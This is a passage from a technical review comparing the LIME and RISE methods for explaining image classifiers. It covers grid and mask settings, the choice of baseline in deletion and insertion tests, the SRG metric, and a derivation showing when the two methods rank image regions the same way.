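Sakowicz tested RISE over a wider range of settings, with grids from 4 × 4 to 9 × 9 and seven values of p from 0.125 to 0.875. He used 5,000 masks per map but only two photographs, and warns that the results may not generalise. He recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the image visible. Above that range, RISE locates the evidence less reliably, and very low values of p slow convergence.

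He then tested the same grids on 200 photographs with 4,000 masks, using p = 0.25 and p = 0.5. The table shows the results for p = 0.5. The pointing score is the share of maps whose highest point fell inside a box people drew around the object, so it measures agreement with people, not faithfulness.

| Grid | Deletion | Insertion | Standard deviation of insertion between runs | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
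| 4 × 4 | 0.126 | 0.628 | 0.015 | 71% |
| 5 × 5 | 0.110 | 0.643 | 0.016 | 79% |
| 7 × 7 | 0.099 | 0.658 | 0.022 | 85% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.093 | 0.661 | 0.028 | 86% |

Every score improved as the grid became finer, but most of the improvement came by the 7 × 7 grid. Between 7 × 7 and 9 × 9, insertion improved by only 0.004, while a typical photograph's insertion score varied by 0.028 between runs. With p = 0.25, deletion and pointing scores were better on every grid, but insertion scores were slightly worse on all except the coarsest.

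The improvement may come from weaker blur rather than from having more cells, because smaller cells also mean less blur in RISE. Sakowicz's variant, which has irregular cells and adjustable blur, helps to separate the two effects. In the test on two photographs, finer cells made that variant's average deletion score worse. When he matched its blur to that of RISE, finer cells improved the score. This suggests that weaker blur caused much of the gain.

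### Feature slicing and saliency misattribution

Sakowicz describes two side effects of random masks. The first, which he calls feature slicing, occurs when the boundary between two cells runs through a feature, so the classifier can fully recognise the feature only when both cells are visible. With p = 0.125, each cell is visible in one mask out of 8, but both are visible together in only one out of 64.

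He demonstrated this on a photograph of goldfish by drawing cells by hand, so that each fish had its own cell. When he drew a boundary through the fish with the highest score, a different fish scored highest. When he split that fish too, the highest score moved to a part of the first fish. The photograph and the classifier were the same each time.

RISE's random shifts reduce this effect, but small cells still cut features more often. A feature 20 pixels square fits inside a single cell 41% of the time with 56-pixel cells and 14% of the time with 32-pixel cells. With 16-pixel cells, every shift cuts it. Shifting the grid then only spreads the loss evenly, unless the classifier can recognise the parts separately.

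The second side effect, saliency misattribution, raises the score of an irrelevant region because it is visible in the same masks as an important one. Sakowicz used a photograph of a dog and a cat to show that this becomes more noticeable as p rises. When p was 0.9, an empty area scored almost as high for "dog" as the dog itself. The cat's area still scored low because the probabilities add up to 1 and showing the cat took some away from "dog".

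Adding masks reduces only part of the misattribution, though Sakowicz writes that it reduces misattribution in general. When the number of masks is limited, some irrelevant cells happen to appear with the important one more often than others do, which changes the ranking. This effect fades as the number of masks grows. Sakowicz notes that it shows up as visual noise in maps with more than 100 cells. The raised zero point that gave the grass a score of 0.525 remains even with unlimited masks, but it doesn't change the ranking.

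### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and compare them with one another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested RISE with three grids on both kinds of network, using MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers.

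| Network | 8 × 8 (200 images) | 16 × 16 (50 images) | 32 × 32 (50 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |

The researchers conclude that the coarse 8 × 8 grid was not the only cause of RISE's poor results on these images, because finer grids brought no consistent improvement. ViT-Tiny's score became much worse with the 16 × 16 grid, rising from 0.656 to 0.989.

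However, the test doesn't separate the effect of smaller cells from that of too few masks. The paper lists the number of masks as an untested setting, so 1,024 cells apparently got no more masks than 64 cells. An object covering a quarter of the image would need about 1,600 masks with 64 cells and 410,000 with 1,024, according to the estimate for RISE. The number of images also changed from 200 to 50 after the first column, which makes the sharp rise for ViT-Tiny harder to interpret. Between the two finer grids, which used the same number of images, all four networks did slightly better with the smaller cells, although noise alone would have made them worse.

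Some newer variants of RISE hide a transformer's internal patches, called tokens, instead of areas of the image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining classifiers of tissue images, says that one of them, Transformer Input Sampling, locates evidence more precisely at the level of patches. The review also says transformer variants still need systematic validation, and recommends that RISE users report the number, size and spacing of the masks.

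## Can deletion and insertion scores be trusted?

Much of the evidence on grids and segments comes from deletion and insertion scores. Both scores are computed from partly hidden images, as LIME and RISE explanations are, so they share many of those methods' weaknesses.

### The baseline can decide the winner

In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George compared five supposedly neutral baselines: black, mid-grey, white, a heavily blurred copy of the image, and the average colour of the training photographs, which is RISE's usual baseline. They made RISE maps for ResNet-50 with 16,384 masks each and left out photographs whose maps still differed between runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain their results. In the four examples they show, the baseline changed which parts of the image stood out. For a photograph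 of a bird, one map highlighted the left wing and another the feet.

The scores also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. The researchers compared RISE with Grad-CAM, which builds a map from a network's gradients and the activity in its last convolutional layer. For a photograph of a flamingo, RISE had the better deletion score when the deleted pixels were replaced with blur, but Grad-CAM had the better score when they were replaced with the average colour. Even when both tests used blur, RISE scored better on deletion and Grad-CAM scored better on insertion.

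These results come from single photographs, and averages over thousands might not reverse so easily. In a test by Blücher and colleagues that filled removed regions by inpainting, Shapley values had an average SRG of 0.47 when calculated with the same inpainting and 0.40 when calculated with the average colour. The best other method scored 0.35. The mismatch lowered the score by 0.07, which could reverse a close result but not a wide one. A deletion test with a flat grey baseline is likely to favour RISE over the LIME package, which replaces each superpixel with its own average colour. The best remedy is to give both methods the same baseline and then repeat the test with a different one.

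Blur also causes a problem for insertion, which is supposed to start from an image with no evidence for the class. Brunke and colleagues warn that the blur Petsiuk and colleagues used can leave the class score well above zero. They chose a blur twice as wide, but even that may not be enough. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, applied a blur of that width to 2,000 correctly classified photographs, and the class score still averaged 0.32. A high starting score raises every map's insertion score and leaves a good map less room to score above a poor one.

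Averaging deletion scores across photographs also gives more weight to those the model classifies confidently, because a curve that starts at a class score of 0.9 can fall further than one that starts at 0.4. Dividing each curve by its starting score would correct this.

### Jigsaw puzzles and mazes

In Agarwal and Nguyen's paper, a classifier gave one photograph a score of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the score to 0.391. When LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, the score fell to 0.003. The score probably fell further in the second case because the network had never seen a photograph with large grey holes in it, but a deletion test would count the background as more important than the car.

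Agarwal and Nguyen made 500 LIME samples for each of 200 photographs by greying out superpixels. The classifier gave about a fifth of these 100,000 images one of just three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a fungus). When the researchers replaced the grey with content from DeepFill, an inpainting network, the labels spread almost evenly over the classes.

They called this version LIME-G and compared it with ordinary LIME on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. Both versions used 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks.

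| Deletion score (lower is better) | Random map | LIME | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.208 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Places365 | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.158 |

The deletion test still replaced pixels with grey, as ordinary LIME does. This gave LIME an advantage, which makes LIME-G's better score more convincing. On ImageNet, LIME-G's improvement over LIME was about a quarter of LIME's improvement over a random map. LIME-G also matched human-drawn boxes slightly better, with a localisation error of 26.6% against 28.1% for LIME, but the two were about equal on a third measure.

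LIME-G was also more stable. Over five runs with 500 masks each, its maps were more alike than LIME's, and this advantage was about three times as large with 150 superpixels as with 50. When nearly every grey image scores close to zero, the linear model has little except noise to fit. However, ordinary LIME was more stable for birds and medium-sized objects.

Inpainting can add new evidence to the area it is supposed to hide. DeepFill was trained to fill a hole from its surroundings, so when Agarwal and Nguyen gave it only a bird, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. The same could happen in a LIME sample that hides most of the background, or near the start of an insertion test. Inpainting is also slow. At the quoted 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, 1,000 masks would take more than three minutes.

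Covering an object with grey can also leave enough evidence for a classifier to recognise it. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the birds in 1,000 photographs, and a classifier still named the right species in 13.3% of them when the birds were greyed out and 26.4% when they were blurred. The figure was 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. The low figure for noise doesn't prove that noise is the best baseline, because the network may fail from confusion by the noise rather than from loss of evidence.

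### Convolutional networks and transformers

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues tested how much of this problem comes from the network. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer, they dropped the corresponding tokens, so the network received nothing in their place.

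As patches of the image were blacked out, ResNet-50 began to predict labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original one. They changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were removed first. ViT-S, whose patches were dropped instead of blacked out, usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. Blacking out the patches also affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, so the architecture or its training accounts for part of the difference.

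The researchers then ran LIME on both networks with eight baseline colours. For ResNet-50, the top patches agreed between colours barely more than randomly chosen patches would. This was a harsh test, because the colours were black, white and six vivid ones, with no grey. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling noise, because 1,000 masks are few for 196 patches. For ViT-S, the top patches agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour.

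In another experiment, more relevant to the reliability of deletion scores, Jain and colleagues removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. They used four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a second copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random order. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish LIME from a random order. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation was clearly the best.

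Deletion scores may still be useful for some convolutional networks. In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments, which also used a ResNet-50, LIME clearly beat a random map. They used 50 large superpixels rather than 196 small patches, and Jain and colleagues found a weaker effect with very large patches. The problem is therefore probably worst for maps with many small regions.

Natural-looking content isn't always a better baseline. When Blücher and colleagues filled the hidden regions with pieces of another training photograph, the class score fell steeply, which they attribute to the new content contradicting what remained of the original. The score stayed highest when a diffusion model generated content to fit the visible parts. For a transformer, the diffusion fill gave almost the same curve as dropping the hidden tokens.

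### From 23 rankings to 7

Deletion and insertion can rank different methods best even when both use the same baseline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that different tests of this kind produce conflicting rankings. To measure how common the conflict is, Blücher and colleagues ranked six explanation methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs in each of 40 set-ups, which combined five baselines, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and two networks.

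Across the 40 set-ups, removing the most important pixels first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. Removing the least important first is the same as running insertion backwards, provided that both use the same baseline. Because the rankings varied so much, a researcher could often have found a set-up in which a preferred method won.

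The random map explains much of the conflict. Let R be the area under its curve, D a method's deletion score and I its insertion score. The method's gain over chance is

R − D for deletion, which is at most R, and

I − R for insertion, which is at most 1 − R.

If the baseline confuses the network, the score collapses whichever part of the image is removed, and R might be 0.1. Even a perfect map could then beat chance by only 0.1 on deletion, but by up to 0.9 on insertion. If a less confusing baseline gave an R of 0.7, deletion would separate the methods better. Agarwal and Nguyen's random maps had an R of about 0.21 on ImageNet, so their deletion test could do little to separate good maps from very good ones.

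Adding the two gains removes R:

SRG = (R − D) + (I − R) = I − D.

SRG has a theoretical maximum of 1 for every baseline. With SRG, the 40 set-ups produced 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, the standard deviation was about 0.11 for each gain alone and 0.02 for SRG.

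However, LIME and RISE were not among the ranked methods, which all used a network's gradients or internal layers. Agreement among the 40 tests also doesn't prove faithfulness, because they can all share the same error. SRG cancels R because R is the same for every map, but it can't cancel an effect that depends on the shape of the hidden area. If scattered holes disrupt the network's output more than one compact hole does, a map with scattered peaks will get a different SRG score from an equally faithful map with a single peak.

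The subtraction also requires deletion and insertion to use the same baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each, so R has two values in their tests, and subtracting their published deletion scores from their insertion scores doesn't give a proper SRG.

An easier precaution is to report reference scores. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends scoring a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. LIME's deletion score of 0.136 is hard to judge alone, but comparing it with 0.208 for a random order shows that LIME found some regions that matter to the classifier.

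### Which pixel in a segment goes first?

Deletion removes pixels in order of their scores, but LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score. The program must break these ties, and how it does so can change the result.

Suppose the highest-ranked segment covers the left half of an image. The evidence fills the top half of that segment, a quarter of the image, and the class score is 0.8 times the visible share of the evidence. If the program removes the segment from the top down, the score falls from 0.8 to 0 as it removes the first quarter of the image, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If it works from the bottom up, the score stays at 0.8 for the first quarter and falls to 0 over the second, so the area is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The table also shows insertion, with pixels restored in the same order.

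| How the program treats the segment | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top to bottom | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bottom to top | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Whole segment in one step | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The LIME map is the same in all three rows. With small steps, a smooth map that peaked on the evidence would score 0.10 on deletion, and the score would be fair because the map located the evidence inside the segment. LIME could score the same or much worse, depending on the program's scanning order. With steps of half an image, both maps would score 0.20, so the scores would not show the smooth map's advantage.

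Averaging over many photographs removes some of this luck, but perhaps not all of it. Animals usually have their heads above their legs, so a top-down order would tend to remove the head first. If the classifier relies on heads, LIME's scores would look better than they should.

SRG can either cancel the effect of ties or double it, depending on how the program orders tied pixels. In the table, deletion and insertion follow the same list of pixels, so a favorable order improves both scores. A program can instead sort the pixels separately for each direction and break ties from the top down both times. Hiding the least important pixels first then gives an area of 0.50, and the SRG is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Breaking ties from the bottom up gives 0.70 − 0.30, which is also 0.40. The effect of tie order cancels exactly whenever the pixels' effects on the score simply add together, as they do here.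 Papers rarely include such details, but Pihlgren and Främling state that their program removed tied pixels in an arbitrary fixed order.

Their large steps limit the effect. They tested ten versions of each image, from intact to fully hidden, so each step removed a ninth of the image, or five to six of about 49 segments. The order of pixels within a segment mattered only when the segment was split between two steps. Agarwal and Nguyen removed 1,792 pixels at a time, nearly two average superpixels, while Brunke and colleagues removed single pixels. If a superpixel map were tested one pixel at a time, the tie-breaking rule would determine the order of removal for about a thousand steps in every segment.

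Ties matter most when a map has a few large segments or scores only some of its segments. If LIME keeps five of 60 equal-sized superpixels, the other 55 are tied at zero, so the order in which 92% of the image is deleted or inserted is arbitrary.

Shuffling the tied pixels at random avoids a preferred direction, but it leaves scattered holes throughout the segment. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in class score during deletion to both the loss of information and the isolation of the remaining pixels. Random shuffling adds isolation, so it could improve a superpixel map's deletion score without the map being more accurate. Blücher and colleagues avoid ties by averaging each pixel map within regions and removing whole regions. This treats all methods alike but discards any accurate detail that a smooth map has inside a region.

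### Retraining the network

If a network handles masked images poorly because it wasn't trained on any, one solution is to train it on them. Jain and colleagues describe remove and retrain (ROAR), a test that trains new copies of the network on images with missing pixels and measures how the removal affects those copies. They tried a simpler version, retraining ResNet-50 once with a random half of the patches blacked out. The retrained network's LIME explanation then clearly beat the random one. Retraining changed both the explanations and the test, so this result doesn't show which had been at fault.

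A retrained network may also use different evidence from the original. Suppose the original network recognised a bird only by its head. If the new copy is trained on images with the head removed, it can learn to use the wing and classify the bird just as well. The test would then wrongly suggest that the head was unimportant to the original network.

Retraining also takes time and hardware. Training ResNet-50 took Jain and colleagues about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Someone who can only query a classifier can't retrain it. Retraining makes most sense for a developer who will use the retrained network, because the explanations and tests then describe the network people will rely on.

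### Artificial images with known evidence

Hesse and colleagues use artificial birds, so they can remove a beak or a wing and still have a complete scene, without a grey hole. Their reference measurement therefore needs no baseline. The change in the network's output gives a reference value for the removed part, which they can compare with an explanation.

This is better evidence than a box drawn by a person, because the reference comes from the network's behaviour. But removing one part at a time misses duplicated evidence, as the sliding grey square does, unless researchers also remove parts together. LIME and RISE also still need a baseline to make their maps. A method that works well on simple artificial birds may do worse on photographs, where the evidence can be a texture or a patch of background rather than a part with a name.

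Measures designed for ordinary photographs may not suit satellite and aerial images, so Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten measures and five explanation methods, including LIME, on these images.

### Do good maps help people?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier's label was right. The images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs of dog breeds, and versions of both altered to fool the classifier. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the class score. Others also saw either a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier, or three similar training photographs.

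| What people saw besides the label | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, a map unrelated to the classifier helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did. The researchers also compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well the maps matched human boxes, including the pointing score. The correlation was never above 0.22 and was mostly close to zero. The study didn't test LIME, RISE, deletion or insertion, so it is stronger evidence against judging maps by human boxes than against deletion scores.

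A test with users also measures something other than faithfulness. The researchers noticed that maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. A faithful map can also highlight the object when the label is wrong, because a network may base its prediction on the correct part of a dog and still get the breed wrong.

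## Which method gives more faithful maps, and why?

The first direct comparison appeared in the 2018 paper that introduced RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues used four methods to explain the top predictions of two networks on ImageNet's validation photographs, and calculated deletion and insertion scores for each method.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
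|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding square | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first and LIME second in every column. The smallest gap between them, 0.0034 for deletion on VGG16, is slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.0025 across RISE's three runs. The other gaps are far too large to be due to RISE's run-to-run variation.

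Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's lower scores to its superpixels, but LIME also used only 1,000 masks, while RISE used 8,000 for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16. The methods also differed in their mask edges and final calculations, and the constant baseline in the deletion test may have favoured RISE. The benchmark can help someone choose between the two programs at these settings, but it can't show which of the differences affected the scores.

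### Digits, small photographs and mammograms

RISE also did better when *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) tested both methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet, using black for deleted pixels.

| Images | LIME deletion | RISE deletion | LIME insertion | RISE insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.388 | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.978 |
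| CIFAR | 0.221 | 0.124 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The deletion gap was largest on the MNIST digits, and the survey notes that methods based on segments performed poorly on low-resolution images. An MNIST image is only 28 pixels wide and a pen stroke only a few, so a superpixel can easily combine part of the digit with its background. On ImageNet the deletion scores were almost equal, but RISE was still clearly better on insertion.

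A good insertion score doesn't guarantee a good deletion score. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested RISE and seven other methods, not including LIME, on ResNet-50. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.642, but came sixth on deletion with 0.134. The sliding square did much better on deletion, scoring 0.088, although RISE had beaten it on that measure in 2018 on a network of the same design. RISE's 2018 deletion lead over LIME was only 0.014, smaller than this reversal, so it may not hold under different settings.

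The result was less clear for medical images. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan trained a small convolutional network to separate benign from malignant mammograms, and it classified 96.4% of 56 test images correctly. They set Quickshift to produce many small segments, because tumours can be tiny, and kept LIME's six highest-ranked segments. From RISE and from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, they took as many top-ranked pixels as those six segments contained.

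On average, LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels, ranging from 8% to 52% across images. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the six segments covered. If they covered 10%, two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top pixels on average, so 28% would show some agreement beyond chance.

Two radiologists rated the maps for ten mammograms from 0 to 3, according to how well they matched the areas the radiologists considered important. Adding up the ratings gives totals out of 30:

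| | LIME | RISE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Second radiologist | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, probably because it scores pixels instead of superpixels. Only the first radiologist's ratings support this conclusion. The second radiologist gave LIME and RISE the same total rating and preferred SHAP, which also uses segments.

The ratings measure agreement with doctors, not faithfulness to the network. All three methods highlighted the background in the same images, usually ones in which the breast had an irregular shape. The network may therefore be using the background. Rafferty and colleagues assume instead that the explanations were at fault, because the network was so accurate, but a network can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence, as the wolf classifier did with snow. Replacing the background and querying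 the network again would test whether the network relies on it.

### Two calculations with the same ranking

LIME and RISE are closely related when they use the same regions and masks, although LIME fits a linear model to the class scores and RISE averages them.

Suppose the image has fixed regions with sharp edges, each region is visible with keep probability p independently of the others, and both methods have unlimited samples. Let z_j be 1 when region j is visible and 0 when it is hidden. RISE's score for region j, S_j, is the average class score over the masks that show it, and f̄ is the average class score over all masks.

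LIME without a locality kernel or a penalty finds its weights by ordinary least squares. Because the regions are independent, each weight depends only on how the class score varies with that region:

w_j = Cov(f, z_j) / Var(z_j).

The covariance is the average of f · z_j minus the product of the two separate averages. Since f · z_j equals the class score when region j is visible and zero otherwise, its average is p · S_j. The covariance is therefore

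p · S_j − p · f̄ = p · (S_j − f̄).

The variance of a switch that is on with probability p is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

w_j = (S_j − f̄) / (1 − p), or S_j − f̄ = (1 − p) · w_j.

The mean f̄ and the factor 1 − p are the same for every region, so LIME and RISE rank the regions identically. For p = 0.5, the result is the wide-kernel formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derived for LIME. For any p, the right-hand side of the first equation is Hatakeyama and colleagues' corrected RISE score.

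The dog example confirms the relationship. The average class score is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.746 when p = 0.8.

| Region | p | RISE score | RISE score minus mean | LIME weight | (1 − p) × LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Body | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Head | 0.8 | 0.850 | 0.104 | 0.52 | 0.104 |
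| Body | 0.8 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| Grass | 0.8 | 0.756 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

Changing p alters the weights of the head and the body because the two interact, but it alters LIME's and RISE's results in the same way. Deletion, insertion and SRG depend only on the ranking, so under these conditions these tests would score both calculations the same. Although RISE never fits a linear model, it handles interactions no better than LIME, because its region scores contain exactly the same information as LIME's weights.

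### When the rankings differ

LIME's locality kernel can break this agreement because it gives more weight to masks that show more of the image. Suppose a picture of a bird has three regions: the head, the wing and a branch. The class score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if the head or the wing is visible, plus 0.2 if the branch is visible.

| Calculation, p = 0.5 | Head | Wing | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
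| LIME, all masks equal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LIME, default kernel | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With the default kernel, LIME ranks the branch first. The kernel gives more weight to nearly complete images, where the head and the wing are often both visible and hiding only one doesn't change the classifier's output. Neither ranking is wrong, because RISE's describes images that are about half hidden and LIME's describes images closer to the original.

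The kernel has much less effect when there are many regions. With 60 superpixels, half of them visible, showing one more raises a mask's weight by only about 5.5%, which is roughly equivalent to raising the keep probability from 0.50 to 0.51. In the three-region dog example, the default kernel had about the same effect as raising that probability to 0.8. The kernel is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference between LIME and RISE for an ordinary photograph with default settings.

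RISE's random shifts and soft edges matter more. The derivation assumes fixed regions that appear independently, but neighbouring pixels in a RISE mask usually appear together, so each pixel's score includes some of its neighbours' effects.

The two calculations also handle sampling noise differently. If the random masks happen to show the grass in the dog photograph more often with the head than without it, RISE assigns some of the head's importance to the grass. LIME estimates all the weights together, so it can separate the two effects.

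This separation has a cost, because estimating d weights uses up part of the data. If N is comfortably larger than d and V is the variance of the class score, the sampling variances are approximately

- **LIME's weight:** V(1 − R²) / (p(1 − p)(N − d))
- **difference between the averages with the region visible and hidden:** V / (p(1 − p)N).

R² here is the share of the variance that the linear model would explain with unlimited masks. The second line describes RISE's ranking when the program divides by the actual number of masks that show each region. LIME has less noise when

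R² > d/N.

For 49 regions and 400 masks, R² only has to exceed 0.12. With 8,000 masks the threshold falls to 0.006, but both methods then have so little noise that the choice between them hardly matters. With 50 masks it rises to 0.98. The approximation is inaccurate when the number of masks is so close to the number of regions, but it correctly suggests that LIME will perform poorly.

### More than 300 combinations

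Pihlgren and Främling tested the parts of these methods separately. They combined different regions, masks, budgets and calculations into more than 300 versions of the five-step procedure. They used each version to explain the top predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The experiment took almost a billion queries. In a smaller check on the full set of 50,000 photographs, they found no statistically significant difference from the results on the 1,000.

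The regions were either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC superpixels with 49 starting centres. Either RISE's bilinear enlargement or a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels softened the grid's edges. SLIC always had the Gaussian blur, because bilinear enlargement only works on a grid. Every version faded hidden regions towards ImageNet's average colour, so LIME and RISE had the same baseline.

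The experiment's "LIME" is an ordinary least-squares fit without a locality kernel, and its "RISE" is the average class score over masks that leave a region visible. Apart from the soft edges, these are the two calculations in the derivation above. The average divides by the actual number of masks that show the region, which removes the noise that RISE's published formula gets from dividing by the expected number.

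The table gives the average SRG in per cent for each kind of mask. A random ranking would average zero.

| Masks | Sample budget | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region hidden at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region visible at a time | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 50 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 400 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
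| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 400 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random masks, LIME and RISE were almost equal, as the derivation predicts. With 400 masks, LIME led by 1.2 points. This fits the noise rule if the linear model explained more than about 12% of the variance in the class scores.

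With 50 random masks, RISE gave far more faithful maps than LIME, because LIME had to fit as many unknowns as it had class scores. Without extra scores, the fit turns every interaction between regions into an error in the weights.

The dog example shows how this happens. LIME has four unknowns there, so it can fit any four suitable masks exactly:

- Masks 110, 101, 011 and 000 give weights of 0.55 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0.10 for the grass.
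- Masks 100, 010, 001 and 111 give 0.55 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0 for the grass.

Both fits have an R² of 1, but neither gives the grass the weight of 0.05 that it gets from all eight masks. With 50 unknowns, the errors can be much larger, because some masks nearly repeat the information in others and the fit magnifies the small differences between them. RISE avoids this problem by averaging the roughly 25 class scores available for each region, so its estimate is noisy but not unstable.

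LIME still scored 6.8 instead of zero, possibly because SLIC sometimes returns fewer than 49 segments, which would leave a few more class scores than coefficients to fit. This score is for unpenalised least squares. The LIME package applies a ridge penalty by default, which would make the weights more stable, so the package might do better with 50 masks.

The choice of masks made a bigger difference than the choice between LIME and RISE. Pihlgren and Främling's entropic sampling resembles the default in Kernel SHAP, a version of LIME that estimates Shapley values. Entropic sampling starts with the intact image and the fully hidden one, then uses masks with only one region hidden or only one visible, then two, and so on. Even with thousands of masks, it scored much lower than random sampling with 400.

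The order of the masks may explain part of this. With 49 regions, the first 100 masks cover the intact image, the fully hidden image, and each region hidden alone or shown alone. With 400 masks in total, only 300 are left for the 2,352 possible masks that hide or show just two regions. If the program goes through the pairs in a fixed order, most of those 300 involve the same few regions, and the others get little extra data. A calculation based on the average score when a region is hidden even got worse with more masks, falling from 13.3 at 50 masks to 9.0 at 400.

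### Superpixels and soft scores

Pihlgren and Främling also compared giving every pixel in a region the same score with giving each pixel its own. In the second method, a pixel's score is an average of the regions' scores, weighted by how much each region's soft mask affects that pixel. If the head scores 0.55 and the body 0.25, a border pixel that belongs equally to both gets 0.40. This calculation needs no extra queries.

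The next table shows the average SRG in per cent over all eight sampling set-ups.

| Regions and edges | LIME, one score per region | LIME, one score per pixel | RISE, one score per region | RISE, one score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, bilinear | 14.9 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Grid, Gaussian | 15.0 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, Gaussian | 17.4 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 18.8 |

Replacing grid cells with SLIC segments, while keeping the Gaussian edges, raised LIME's average by 2.4 points with region scores and 1.4 with pixel scores. For RISE, the gains were 2.2 and 1.0. Scoring each pixel separately added 0.8 to 2.0 points. Together, the two changes raised each method's average by about 3 points over a bilinear grid with region scores. The type of blur made almost no difference on the grid.

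The gains from SLIC segments and pixel scores overlap, probably because both make the map less blocky. SLIC's segments follow edges in the photograph, and pixel scores soften the jumps between regions. Pixel scores may also have a small advantage in the test because they leave fewer ties to break.

RISE appears to lead LIME by 0.6 to 1.1 points throughout this table, but the lead comes entirely from the test with 50 random masks. RISE was 9.2 points ahead in that test, which adds 1.15 points to its average over the eight set-ups. LIME equalled or beat RISE in the other seven. Without the 50-mask test, LIME would lead on average, 17.9 to 17.5.

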